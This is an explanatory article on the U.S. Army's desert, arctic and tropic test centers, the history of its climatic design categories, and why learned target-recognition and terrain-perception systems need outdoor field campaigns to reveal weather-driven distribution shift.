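# Natural-environment test centers and field campaigns for military perception systems

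## What natural-environment testing is, and what learned perception asks of it

Natural-environment testing means testing equipment outdoors, in a real climate and on real terrain. Armies do it because a truck or a radio that works at the factory can fail in desert dust, in Alaskan cold or after a wet season in a tropical forest. The United States Army runs permanent centers for such tests in Arizona, Alaska and the tropics.

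The equipment now includes software that interprets sensor data. One kind finds and identifies military objects in images (automatic target recognition, or ATR). Another works out which ground a robot vehicle can cross. Many of these programs rely on learned perception, which means developers train them on examples so that they can turn new sensor data into detections, classifications or maps of passable ground. Outdoor conditions can spoil the output even when all the hardware works, so this software is difficult to test with methods developed for engines and batteries.

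### Developmental and operational testing

American defense programs distinguish between developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, such as whether an engine starts after a night at the required temperature or a vehicle climbs the required slope. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions, and evaluators assess whether they can do their job with it. A radio could pass every developmental test and still fail the operational one because soldiers wearing arctic mittens can't turn its knobs.

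*Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (National Academies, 2006) sets out a sequence in which developmental tests verify the design before prototype production begins, and operational tests come at the end, just before the decision to manufacture at full rate. The order affects cost because a fault found early requires a redesign, while one found late may be in hardware the Army has already paid for. Outdoor tests can serve either purpose. The same division applies to learned software, for which operational testers use the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) and developmental testers use its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

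### Chambers, simulations and the open air

A climatic chamber is an enclosed facility that reproduces set temperatures, humidity or other conditions. Its main advantage is control, since the tester can choose a temperature, hold it for as long as the test needs, and repeat the whole trial later. But it reproduces only a few stresses at a time, whereas a vehicle in the desert encounters heat, strong sunlight, blowing dust and a washboard road all at once.

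Chambers also reproduce only part of a cold region's environment. *TOP 1-1-017* (2009), an Army test procedure, describes cold regions by their low temperatures, strong seasons with marked changes in sunlight, frozen moisture in the air, frozen soil, and water that freezes and thaws. A chamber easily supplies the low temperature but has no low winter sun or thawing ground.

Simulation replaces the physical test with computation. It is cheap to repeat and can cover dangerous cases safely, but it includes only the effects its programmers put in. To test a camera-based detector, a simulator must also render images close enough to those the real camera would produce, which is difficult.

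Natural-environment testing exposes a system to many outdoor conditions at once, and testers cannot control them. Mark Schauer, who writes for Yuma Proving Ground, the Army's organization for natural-environment testing, calls natural environments uncontrollable in *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center* (Schauer, 2025), and testers sometimes use a chamber when the weather doesn't provide the conditions they need. Yet in *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground tests Next Generation Rocket Assisted Projectile*, Schauer (2026) also maintains that no laboratory, chamber or computer simulation can duplicate such testing. The proving ground has an obvious interest in that claim, which seems too strong for a single stress such as low temperature, where a chamber may give the cleaner result. The claim is much more convincing for perception software, because engineers can cool a camera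 to −40° in a chamber, but the chamber has no treeline, snowfield or vehicle half a mile away for the camera to record.

### The three American centers

Yuma Proving Ground oversees three test centers. Yuma Test Center, in the Arizona desert, has about 200 miles of surveyed road courses, with slopes of up to about 30 percent on the hilly ones (Schauer, 2025, *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground*). The Arctic Regions Test Center operates from Fort Greely, Alaska. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) lists facilities in Hawaii, Panama and Suriname for the Tropic Regions Test Center.

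The Alaskan center has changed its name several times, and older documents use the older names. According to a U.S. Army history of Fort Greely, it was the Arctic Test Center until July 1976, when its commander had it renamed the Cold Regions Test Center because "Arctic" suggested ice caps and trackless waste, and Fort Greely has neither. By May 2024 the Army had restored "Arctic" to the name to stress how extreme the conditions are, as Schauer (2024) reports in *New commander takes reins at U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center*. The 1976 reasoning still matters. The Army likened the weather at Fort Greely to that of northern Europe, Siberia and much of China, and that resemblance is a large part of the site's value. An environmental analog is a test site that stands in for a distant area because its climate, terrain and vegetation are similar.

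### What the sensors measure

A visible-light camera records light that the scene reflects, usually as red, green and blue values for each pixel. Its image of a parked truck changes with the height of the sun, cloud cover, the color of the vegetation and whatever lies on the ground. At night the camera needs a lamp or very sensitive electronics.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm, so it works in the dark. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) explains that this is why researchers often use infrared to find vehicles from drones. Thermal images still vary with conditions. A truck that has just stopped has a bright engine compartment, but at dawn the same truck may be almost the same temperature as the gravel under it and nearly vanish. The paper also describes large differences within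 and between infrared data sets, which vary in weather, time of day, flight altitude and sensor.

Lidar measures distance by sending out short laser pulses and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after one microsecond has traveled about 300 meters, so the surface that reflected it is 150 meters away. Hundreds of thousands of these measurements each second build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Color and daylight have little effect on the result, but falling snow and dust also reflect the pulses and can fill the cloud with false points.

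Radar does something similar with radio waves. The delay of the echo gives distance, and a shift in its frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Darkness does not affect radar, and dust and fog affect it only a little. But the image is usually coarser, and the strength of a vehicle's echo depends heavily on the angle at which its metal surfaces face the antenna.

### How developers train and test a model

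Developers of machine-learning systems collect examples and let a training procedure find the rules, rather than writing the rules themselves as programmers do in ordinary software. For a vehicle detector, each example is an image labeled with the correct answer, such as "tank, here." The procedure runs the model on an image, compares the output with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation. Testers therefore can't find a mistake by reading the parameters, but they can run the model on data and count its errors.

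The data for that count must be separate from the training data, because a model can score well on familiar images by fitting their quirks. Developers therefore fit the parameters on a training set, use a validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and measure the finished model once on a test set. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) shows the scale of some military research. It uses 360 training images (24 per class), 150 validation images and 432 test images for 15 classes of vehicle.

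If all the images come from the same summer, the test score measures performance only in that summer, even when the training and test images are kept separate. Under the Department of Defense manual, the ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training data, so operational testers must also hold back an independent test set that the developers never receive. This set must include examples unlike those used in training.

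Two ratios summarize a detector's performance. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{vehicles found}}{\text{vehicles found} + \text{vehicles missed}}$$

Precision is the share of its detections that are real vehicles:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{vehicles found}}{\text{vehicles found} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can mislead when a system is looking for something rare. The guidebook's example is a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack". It is right almost every time but useless, because it misses every attack.

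### A summer detector in the snow

Suppose a detector trained only on summer images, with vehicles against grass, dirt and leaves, finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in summer test images. (The figures are invented.) In January a team takes it to a snowfield. The camera and computer work in the cold, and the program draws boxes around objects at its usual rate. But the background is now white, snow hides wheels and rounds off edges, and the shadow under each vehicle has changed or disappeared. The detector finds 60 of every 100 vehicles and labels some snow-covered boulders as trucks.

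When a learned detector makes a mistake, nothing has broken, so there is no visible sign like the puddle under a burst hose, no warning light and no fault in the log. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each bounding box, but the score comes from the same training as the box and can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Researchers call the cause distribution shift: a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. A little arithmetic shows why a single test score can conceal it. If a share $p_c$ of the test images comes from condition $c$, and the detector's error rate in that condition is $e_c$, the overall error rate is

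$$E = \sum_c p_c\, e_c$$

A system with a miss rate of 5 percent in summer and 40 percent in snow has an overall miss rate of 8.5 percent on a test set with nine summer images for every snow image. That sounds tolerable, but a unit that spends the winter in snow will face the 40 percent rate. If the test set has no snow images, nobody will learn of the higher rate from the test.

Real drops in performance can be larger than the one in the invented example. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) used a driving simulator to compare ways of locating the lane on snow-covered rural roads. One approach detects the posts that line German roads and works out the lane from them. With two camera-based post detectors trained on summer scenes, the score for placing the lane in three dimensions was 0.58 in summer and 0.00 in snow, even at the lightest of three snow levels, where the painted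 lines were still visible. Of two lidar-based detectors also trained on summer scenes, one scored 0.53 in summer and 0.51 in snow, and the other scored higher in snow than in summer. After the camera detectors were trained on snow scenes, their score recovered to 0.57.

Programs that look directly for the lane lines also differed in how badly they failed. On a two-dimensional score, two of them fell from 0.92 to 0.06 or lower, while a third fell only from 0.82 to 0.62. Those numbers would have been hard to predict without running the test. They come from simulated posts and lines, so they are of little use for estimating how many tanks a detector would miss.

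*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) includes 55 frames filmed during real snowfall, and nearly all the existing obstacle detectors tried for comparison failed on them. Snowflakes in the air can trigger false alarms, and a drop of water on the lens can hide part of the scene. Two training techniques that helped in daylight, adding noise and blurring the input, made results worse in the snow. Fifty-five frames is a very small sample, and current models trained on far more varied images may well lose less performance in snow, but a developer would have to measure how much less in each case.

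### Ground truth and coverage

To measure a detector's performance, the team in the snowfield needs ground truth, an independent record of which object stood where and in what state. Somebody has to log each vehicle's position, whether its engine was running and whether a net covered it, while instruments record temperature, visibility and snow depth. A driver notices when a vehicle breaks down on a road course, but a detector's misses can only be identified by comparing its output with the ground truth, so a mistake in the record becomes a mistake in the score. A field campaign, which is a planned period of outdoor measurement or testing with instruments recording the conditions, therefore takes a lot of preparation for what may be a few days of data.

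Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a data set or campaign contains. It falls quickly as more conditions are considered. The 15-class vehicle collection described above also has a test set with three types of camouflage (foliage, netting and multi-spectral). The researchers could find foliage and netting images for only seven of the classes, and multi-spectral images for four. The set therefore covers 18 of the 45 possible pairs of vehicle and camouflage, or 40 percent, even without considering season or weather. There are 2,880 combinations of 15 vehicles, four states of camouflage (including none), four seasons, three times of day and four sensors. A few weeks at one site can cover only a small fraction of them. Testers also cannot safely limit themselves to the hottest and coldest places, because a detector may do worse in patchy spring snow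 than at either extreme.

Coverage also does not measure how often each condition occurs. The Department of Defense guidebook treats this separately, as representativeness, which is whether situations appear in the data as often, and in the same combinations, as they will in the mission. A data set with one snowy image covers snow, but one image is too few for a useful estimate of the error rate in snow.

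One response is to generate the missing images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses image generators to make pictures of military vehicles in specified scenes, including desert sand, muddy fields and snow-covered ground. This costs far less than shipping a tank to Alaska. According to the guidebook, however, training on synthetic data helps in the real world only if those data share the relevant statistical patterns with real data, and developers usually do not know beforehand which patterns will matter. Someone therefore still has to go into the field and compare the generated snow with real snow.

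Evaluating a field campaign means first establishing which conditions it covered, in what combinations and with what ground truth. The next step is to identify which conditions it missed, and whether that was for lack of time and money or because nobody could arrange for them to occur. The last is to determine whether anything else can fill those gaps, such as a better-matched site, a simulation, recordings made for some other purpose, or a model that its operators can retrain quickly once they arrive.

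## 1942 to 1979: how the Army turned the world's climates into design categories

Judging how much of the world's weather a test has covered requires deciding which weather counts. Between 1942 and 1979, the Army developed a short list of climatic design types, which are categories of climate written as daily cycles of temperature, humidity and sunlight that equipment must withstand. Earlier lists also included rain, snow, wind and blowing sand, but most of these were no longer prominent by 1969.

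### From landscapes to temperatures

The work began in 1942, when the Quartermaster Corps, which clothed and supplied the Army, started an Environmental Protection Section under Major Paul Siple, a climatologist and Antarctic expert. His team included meteorologists, geologists, geographers, biologists, foresters and soil scientists. They put instruments on test sites and equipment, and wrote reports that matched one region's climate with another's. Ryerson, Page and colleagues trace the documents that followed the section's founding in *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*.

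In 1947 the section produced MIL-STD-210, a military standard on climatic extremes. The Air Force took it over in 1953 for aeronautical use, and the section turned to equipment used on the ground.

The Army's regulations grew broader before they narrowed. A 1950 special regulation covered only temperature. Two years later, Army Regulation (AR) 705-15 added relative humidity, rainfall, snow load, wind, air pressure, blowing snow, and blowing sand and dust. It used tables of extremes that Norman Sissenwine and Arnold Court had compiled.

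In *Climatic Extremes for Military Equipment*, Sissenwine (1951) sorted the environment into seven stresses: heat and cold, humidity, precipitation, wind, penetration and abrasion, salt spray, and atmospheric pressure. He worked out probable and practical extremes for each, and divided ground operation into worldwide, arctic winter, hot desert and moist tropics. He was concerned with conditions that damage equipment or stop it working, so sand matters in his scheme because it gets into machines and wears them down. None of the seven stresses covers whether blowing sand hides a vehicle from view.

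The focus began to narrow to temperature in 1962, when a revision added seasonal maps and more detailed design criteria but gave less weight to everything else. AR 70-38 followed in 1969, describing eight design types and concentrating on temperature and how it changes over the day. In 1971 the Army made the Corps of Engineers responsible for the regulation. The Corps issued a revision in 1979 with what Ryerson and colleagues call minor adjustments to the highest and lowest temperatures.

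The 1979 edition of the U.S. Army's *AR 70-38* stayed in force for about four decades. Several attempts to widen it failed because major commands, including the Army Training and Doctrine Command and the Army Materiel Command, rejected the drafts in review. A new edition finally added terrain factors to the climatic ones in June 2020.

### The eight categories

The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Engineering Design Handbook* (1974) reproduces the categories that applied before the 1979 adjustments. They fall under four types of climate.

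| Climate type | Category | Air temperature over the day, °F (°C) | Relative humidity, % | Solar load, W/m² | Air temperature in storage and transit, °F (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wet | 1. Wet-warm | Nearly constant 75 (24) | 95 to 100 | Negligible | Nearly constant 80 (27) |
| Hot-wet | 2. Wet-hot | 78 to 95 (26 to 35) | 74 to 100 | 0 to 1,135 | 90 to 160 (32 to 71) |
| Hot-wet | 3. Humid-hot coastal desert | 85 to 100 (29 to 38) | 63 to 90 | 0 to 1,135 | 90 to 160 (32 to 71) |
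| Hot-dry | 4. Hot-dry | 90 to 125 (32 to 52) | 5 to 20 | 0 to 1,135 | 90 to 160 (32 to 71) |
| Intermediate | 5. Intermediate hot-dry | 70 to 110 (21 to 43) | 20 to 85 | 0 to 1,135 | 70 to 145 (21 to 63) |
| Intermediate | 6. Intermediate cold | −5 to −25 (−21 to −32) | Near saturation | Negligible | −10 to −30 (−23 to −34) |
| Cold | 7. Cold | −35 to −50 (−37 to −46) | Near saturation | Negligible | −35 to −50 (−37 to −46) |
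| Cold | 8. Extreme cold | −60 to −70 (−51 to −57) | Near saturation | Negligible | −60 to −70 (−51 to −57) |

Each row describes one severe day rather than a region's average weather, so the cold rows leave out summer conditions. Solar load is the heat sunlight delivers to each square meter of surface. The last column gives the air temperature around equipment inside a container or parked vehicle. In the hot-dry category, this air can reach 160 °F, 35 degrees hotter than the air outside.

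A map accompanied the table so that planners could look up which category applied to a country. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center's *Man and Materiel in the Cold Regions* (1978) notes that the regulation left the southern edge of category 6 undefined, so the center adopted the 40th parallel as a reasonable substitute. The map also placed the coldest region of the Northern Hemisphere away from the North Pole, and not particularly above the Arctic Circle.

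Ryerson and colleagues count eight design types in the 1969 regulation, which matches the handbook's table, and seven in the 1979 one. The Cold Regions Test Center was still using eight categories in June 1978, so any change in the number must have come with the 1979 revision. But the only change they describe is small adjustments to the temperature extremes, which would not remove a category.

Part of the difficulty is probably that "type" could refer to either the four climates or the eight daily cycles in the older scheme. The Department of Defense's *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* (1997), which replaced MIL-STD-210, also divides the world's land into four types (basic, hot, cold and severe cold), with nine named cycles. None of these counts matches the seven given by Ryerson and colleagues. Perhaps they merged two cycles or left one out, or the number may simply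 be a mistake. The total makes little difference to equipment makers, who have to meet the requirements of particular cycles.

### How a design temperature is set

The Army accepted that conditions would be worse than the design value for a small, stated share of hours. A designer cannot plan for the worst temperature that will ever occur, because nobody knows what it is and equipment built for it would cost too much.

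According to the Cold Regions Test Center, climatologists set the limits for the three cold categories using hourly temperature readings taken over a number of years. For each category, they took the coldest month at the coldest location and set the limit so that no more than 1 percent of the hours in that month were colder. The limit for extreme cold was −70 °F.

Turned around for heat, the design temperature $T_d$ is the lowest temperature for which

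$$\frac{\text{hours in the worst month hotter than } T_d}{\text{all hours in that month}} \le 0.01$$

A climatologist with hourly July temperatures at Yuma from 1942 to 1968 would have 20,088 readings, or 744 for each of the 27 Julys. The 1 percent design value for Yuma is the temperature that only the hottest 200 readings exceed, which averages a little over seven hours each July. Death Valley and parts of northwest Africa are hotter, but their hourly records from that period are less complete, so the climatologist would take the hourly temperature pattern of a hot day at Yuma and extrapolate it to those places.

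The hot-dry cycle peaks at 125 °F. If the one percent rule applies to this figure as it does to the cold ones, the air at the harshest site exceeds 125 °F for about seven hours in the worst month, perhaps two hours on each of three or four afternoons. The rest of the cycle represents a plausible day around that peak. The air cools to 90 °F, and the solar load ranges from zero at night to 1,135 watts per square meter. Relative humidity falls from 20 percent to 5 percent as the day warms, mostly because air at 125 °F can hold nearly three times as much water vapor as air at 90 °F.

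The "one percent" is a share of one month, or about seven hours. If no other month is as hot, that is less than 0.1 percent of the year. The figure is not a failure rate, since good equipment may keep working at 126 °F and bad equipment may fail at 100 °F.

A designer also cannot combine one percent values for different kinds of weather without knowing how often they occur together. Suppose 1 percent of the hours in a month, or about seven hours, are extremely hot and 1 percent are extremely dusty. If heat and dust are independent, they coincide in 0.01 percent of the hours, or about four and a half minutes in the month. If the same weather brings both, they could coincide for the full seven hours. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires checking the hourly records.

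The 1997 handbook still reports how often a value occurs in the most severe month, but it no longer calls such values operational extremes, and it now lets the agency buying the equipment decide what frequency is acceptable. It separately gives long-term extremes, which are values likely to occur at least once, for a short time, in 10, 30 or 60 years of exposure. An engineer would need these for equipment that stays outdoors for decades, such as an antenna mast.

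Choosing a threshold is ultimately a decision about cost. The Army Materiel Command conceded in 1974 that most of the equipment it bought to strict environmental requirements would never encounter extreme conditions, but it considered the extra cost fully justified by the assurance that the few exposed items would work. That argument is easier to accept for a rifle than for a warehouse forklift, and the 1997 approach at least lets the buyer treat them differently.

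### Why daily cycles suited chambers

A climatic chamber runs on an hourly schedule of temperature, humidity and lamp settings, so a technician can enter a daily cycle almost unchanged. Rain, mud and blowing dust require special rigs or outdoor testing. Once the regulation concentrated on temperature and humidity, a laboratory could reproduce most of what it required. This is why Ryerson and colleagues call the 1969 version a move away from testing in natural conditions.

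MIL-STD-210 described the climate, AR 70-38 set out which of those conditions Army equipment had to withstand, and MIL-STD-810 specified how to test equipment in the laboratory. STANAG 2895, a NATO standardization agreement, is the allied counterpart to the American climatic documents, and the 1997 handbook implements it for the United States.

The cycles still serve this role. The current *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature* has hour-by-hour tables for its hot categories, although its guidance is to tailor the test to the item. *JOTP-011* (2014), a set of test procedures for munitions, uses one of these cycles to represent storage in extreme heat. The temperature around the munition varies between 33 °C and 71 °C (160 °F) each day for 28 days. The storage column of the older Army table has the same peak.

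A chamber can repeat a trial, so two companies can test competing radios under the same conditions. Chamber time is also cheaper than sending a team to Alaska to wait for a cold night. Ryerson and colleagues favor outdoor testing but accept that a short visit to a natural site may miss the extremes, and that a laboratory may then be the right place to produce them.

The categories also help with contracts, because they replace a vague demand with a number. If an engine must start at −50 °F after a night at that temperature, the buyer and the manufacturer can both tell whether it met the requirement. If it must work "in an Alaskan winter," they may argue about which winter and which part of Alaska. This precision may be one reason that major commands resisted broader versions of the categories, but this is a guess, since Ryerson and colleagues do not give the commands' reasons.

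Like the chamber, the cycles handle combined stresses poorly. The Army Materiel Command's handbook gives examples of such stresses. A sandstorm can strip the paint from a truck, after which moisture corrodes the bare metal. Microbes rot canvas only where it is both warm and damp. In some places, windblown sand had cut telephone poles to half their diameter in less than a year. The handbook lists 21 environmental factors, including terrain, fog, wind, salt, sand and dust, and shock, but the category table gives values for only three: temperature, humidity and solar radiation.

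Ryerson and colleagues report that equipment had failed in recent operations because atmosphere and terrain acted on it together, and that laboratory tests do not always exist for terrain factors such as mud, surface water and frozen soil. They have a stake in the question, since their paper argues for a new regulation, two of them worked at the laboratory responsible for AR 70-38, and a third had headed the natural-environment test office at Yuma. Their examples of failure are general and include no counts, but it is hard to dispute that atmosphere and terrain can combine to make equipment fail.

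A chamber test can also be harsher than the weather. In a real July, the temperature reaches the one percent level for about seven hours in total, while a chamber that repeats the design day for four weeks reaches that peak every day. A part that passes has survived more heat than it is likely to experience outdoors, but it may never have been exposed to blowing dust.

Outdoor testing continued after the 1969 regulation. Montgomery, Brock and colleagues (1976) concluded in *Report of the Army Scientific Advisory Panel Ad Hoc Group on Climatic Testing* that development should include climatic tests in both simulated facilities and natural environments. That seems sensible for hardware, because a chamber can quickly eliminate a fuel pump that freezes. The vehicles that pass can then go outdoors, where the remaining faults are more likely to involve mud, snow and soldiers.

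### What the categories leave out of the picture

The U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Extreme Climatic Conditions* (1979) covers optical equipment, which it lists among the main classes of combat equipment, with a rangefinder as the example. The designer of a rangefinder has to consider whether the climate will fog the lenses, crack the seals or freeze the controls, but does not need to specify what is in view, because a soldier interprets it. In a learned perception system, the view is the input to the software, and the climatic categories provide very little information about what the view contains.

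| What a camera sees | What the older categories specify | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Snow cover | Low temperature and nearly saturated air | Whether snow is present, its depth, its patchiness and what it hides |
| Foliage | In wet-warm, steady warmth, damp air and almost no sun, as on a shaded forest floor | The kind and density of plants, their color and the season |
| Dust | In hot-dry, hot air with low humidity | How much dust is in the air and how far a camera can see through it |
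| Sun angle | The heat that sunlight delivers over the day | The height and direction of the sun, shadows and glare |
| Fog and falling snow | Humidity | Visibility |

The table lists solar load as negligible in all three cold categories. That is reasonable for calculating how much the sun will warm an engine, but it can mislead a camera designer, because a low sun still casts long shadows across snow and shines straight into a lens. The Cold Regions Test Center counted low-angle sun among the most important elements of its environment, along with snow and ice cover, ice fog, and whiteout, in which an overcast sky and the horizon look the same and people lose their sense of depth.

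Two places in the same temperature category can also look quite different. The center compared high mountains in the temperate zone with lowlands in the far north. Their yearly temperature extremes may be similar, but they get very different amounts of sunlight and different quantities and patterns of snowfall. A heater that works at one site should work at the other, but a detector trained on images from one site might do much worse at the other despite their shared temperature category.

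The largest omission is in the middle of the scale, where none of the eight operating cycles includes an air temperature between −5 °F and 70 °F (−21 °C and 21 °C). That range contains the freezing point, and so the first snow of autumn, the spring thaw, most mud and a good deal of fog. An automotive engineer can defend the omission, since an engine that starts at −25 °F and runs at 110 °F will presumably also run at 50 °F. The 1997 handbook partly filled the gap with a cold-wet cycle and data on freezing and thawing, although those too are measures of stress on equipment.

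The categories are more useful for thermal cameras than for ordinary ones. An engineer needs air temperature and solar load to estimate how warm a tank's hull and the ground behind it will be at each hour, and therefore how well the tank will stand out. The estimate also depends on wind, soil moisture and the materials of both surfaces, which the cycles don't include.

Army testers knew about much of what was missing from the category table. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *TOP 1-1-006* (1972), a background guide to desert testing that a test officer could read before planning a trial at Yuma, covers terrain, sand, dust, vegetation and camouflage as well as climate. Contract writers could cite −50 °F from the category table, but it had no comparable figure for a treeline or a half-melted field.

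## How the desert, arctic and tropic test centers run a campaign

Vehicles at an outdoor test center encounter mud, dust and half-melted snow even when these aren't in the contract, but testers still have to choose the site, the month and what to record. The Army developed its test procedures for engines, brakes and guns. Most of the steps also suit cameras and learned detectors, but the records often lack the information needed to score their performance.

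### Yuma

Yuma Proving Ground's history of armored-vehicle testing goes back to World War II, according to its commander, Colonel John Nelson, quoted in *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to Army continuous transformation efforts* (Schauer, 2025). Vehicles drive simulated missions on the surveyed courses, in intense heat during summer tests. Engineers collect dozens of channels of data, including the temperature of each road arm (the lever that carries a tracked vehicle's wheel), and can trace an anomaly to the exact place where it occurred.

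The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Vehicle Test Facilities at Aberdeen Test Center and Yuma Test Center* (2017) lists Yuma's courses. The Middle East course has 20.7 miles of loamy sand and gravel, and Rock Ledge has 3.9 miles of sand and cobbled rock. Yuma also has two dust courses, three short mud courses and concrete slopes as steep as 60 percent. For conditions Yuma lacks, crews can drive to the Imperial Sand Dunes, Death Valley or a mountain research station at 14,200 feet.

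The table gives each course's surface and length, and often its grade, which is most of what an engineer needs to plan a suspension test. An engineer planning a camera test would also need to know what grows beside the road, how far away a parked truck is visible, and which way the course runs relative to the rising sun.

Drone developers like Yuma partly for its clear, stable air and extremely dry climate, according to the U.S. Army's *YPG remains at the forefront of Army transformation efforts*. They also value its control over a large range of radio frequencies. Clear air makes it easier to find out whether an aircraft flies properly. It also gives a recognition system's camera a better view than it may ever have again, so test results may overstate how well the system works elsewhere.

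### Fort Greely

The Alaskan center has more than 670,000 acres (about 1,050 square miles) of ranges and support facilities. Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *Cold Regions Test Center* (2012) gives Fort Greely's average winter daily low as −2 °F, with an extreme of −63 °F and 51 days of snowfall in an average winter. The average winter daily low is higher at Changjin in North Korea (7 °F) and Astana in Kazakhstan (8 °F).

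Winter is the main test season. *Telling the ATEC Story The People Behind Test & Evaluation* (Gibson, 2026) profiles William Dudley, a meteorologist who spends the winter making forecasts, launching weather balloons and collecting data from towers. Test officers need him to tell them how cold it will get and when. He repairs the instruments in summer.

Nearby Delta Junction has only about three hours of daylight in midwinter. The long darkness suits night-vision tests but leaves little time to test ordinary cameras. At 64° north, the noon sun on the winter solstice stands about 90 − 64 − 23.4 = 2.6 degrees above a level horizon. Where mountains don't block the sun, a ten-foot-high vehicle then casts a shadow about 220 feet long.

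Much of the vehicle work takes place at the Mobility Test Complex, which opened in 2004. *Arctic Regions Test Center automotive test track tests for military and private industry* (Schauer, 2025) describes its 3.2-mile paved oval, ice pad, 1,000-by-800-foot pad for hard cornering, and slopes of 5 to 60 percent. The builders replaced the permafrost with gravel so that thawing ground would not deform the track. Commercial carmakers rent the complex when military work is slow, which keeps the snow-making machines running and their operators in practice.

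### Panama and Suriname

The Tropic Regions Test Center owns no land. Since the Army lost its permanent site in Panama in 1999, the center has needed permission from host countries, which American embassies help it get. In Panama it has a small office and maintenance building, and miles of road courses under two or three layers of forest canopy. Staff must keep cutting back the forest.

*The true austere tropics* (Henderson, 2026) describes a second location at Afobaka, in Suriname, with road courses and a landing strip for drones. It stands next to the country's main hydroelectric dam, so it has reliable electricity in a thinly populated forest. Hawaii would be easier to reach, but Robert Dunn, a manager with the center's support contract, explains that it doesn't meet the test definition of a tropical climate because it doesn't get enough warmth and rain at the same time.

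Much of the center's work consists of leaving equipment outdoors. It keeps equipment in cages at several exposure sites, including Breakwater, on the Caribbean coast of Panama, where salt spray adds to the damp. Henderson (2026), in *Equipment vs. the environment*, reports about 2,000 millimeters (79 inches) of rain a year there. Schauer (2022), in *AMPV undergoes intense testing at U.S. Army Tropic Regions Test Center*, gives well over 100 inches for the tropical environment in general. Both figures may be right, since rainfall can vary a lot over short distances.

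### One vehicle at three centers

The Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV) went through testing at all three centers. This 80,000-pound tracked carrier comes in five versions, including an ambulance and a mortar carrier, and replaces the M113, which the Army first fielded in 1962.

A campaign starts with criteria for success and failure, which come mainly from the contract and military requirements documents. Criteria for cold regions are limited and often vague, according to the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Cold Regions Test of Tracked and Wheeled Vehicles* (2015), so testers may have to take them from older procedures, or write their own if everyone involved agrees. Testers may also have quite specific questions. At Yuma in 2018, they wanted to know whether the AMPV's weight would change how its 120-millimeter mortar performed, since the old mortar carrier weighed only about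 30,000 pounds. Schauer (2018), in *New armored vehicle tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*, reports that the AMPV's other four versions were to undergo reliability and performance tests there.

The test plan gives each criterion its own subtest and data sheet. Planning has to begin early, because crews can build new courses in Alaska only while the ground is thawed, and some construction takes one to two years. An officer who wants soldiers as drivers should request them a year ahead. Planners save time by leaving out tests whose results should be the same everywhere. Under the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Arctic Environmental Test of Tracked and Wheeled Vehicles* (1969), testers repeated certain engineering tests in the arctic only if they expected materially different results.

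To decide which conditions matter, planners can consult a risk matrix that the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command built from past tests in the cold. Low temperature is rated "critical" for all seven classes of equipment. Falling snow, freezing rain and hail are "moderate" for ordinary vehicles but "critical" for unmanned ones, perhaps because a robot's sensors have to work through them. Fog, ice fog and whiteout share one row, which contains a single "moderate" rating. That row would be a poor guide to what might obscure a camera's view, though it may fairly summarize what has damaged trucks and guns.

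The same procedure fills part of the gap in the climatic categories described earlier. AR 70-38 sets the upper limit of "basic cold" at −5 °F, but the procedure extends it to the freezing point for outdoor tests. The center's commander must approve any test in severe cold, since armies seldom operate in it.

The standard list of weather instruments has sensors for temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind and solar radiation, and a cone that testers push into snow or soil to measure its firmness. An observer measures winter precipitation by hand. Testers must also record whether snow is falling and whether snow or ice covers the ground.

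Testers can attribute a fault to the cold only if they know how the vehicle behaves without it. They therefore measure acceleration and braking on dry pavement at the start, if they can, and again just before the final inspection. They check doors and hatches in a similar way. After the vehicle has stood in the cold for at least 12 hours, a tester measures the force needed to open each door. If one is too stiff, the tester tries it again after the vehicle has warmed up indoors, because a door that is still stiff then has some other problem.

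The test runs multiply quickly. For braking on ice, drivers make at least three stops at each speed in two temperature bands. With three speeds, that comes to

$$3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18 \text{ stops}$$

The crew repeats the exercise with one side of the vehicle on ice and the other on dry pavement, in both directions, which adds 36 stops. Testing every combination of two drive modes and two tire-pressure settings on a truck would take 216 stops. Those stops cover only one subtest, on a surface that the crew can rebuild with a water tanker.

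Natural cold is harder to arrange. The winter of the AMPV's Alaskan trials was milder than usual, though the temperature still fell below −35 °F. Test officer Stephan Krueger said that "extreme cold comes in windows" (Schauer, 2022, *New Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle shows its stuff at the Army's Cold Regions Test Center*). His team prioritized cold engine starts during the coldest hours, often after blowing cold air over the engine with fans. They spent most of the remaining time on durability driving, and the vehicle covered more than 1,000 miles. Soldiers from a Stryker brigade also rode in the ambulance as patients, and the team wanted to know how slippery its ramp became.

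The AMPV arrived in Panama in October 2021. When the captain of the cargo ship decided to head for another port, staff persuaded a container terminal to unload the vehicle at short notice and collected it in the middle of the night. The vehicle stood outside for 60 days before the driving began. Crews left the mud on it after each day's run, to imitate the worst treatment it might get in a war, and kept a bulldozer ready in case it slid off the course.

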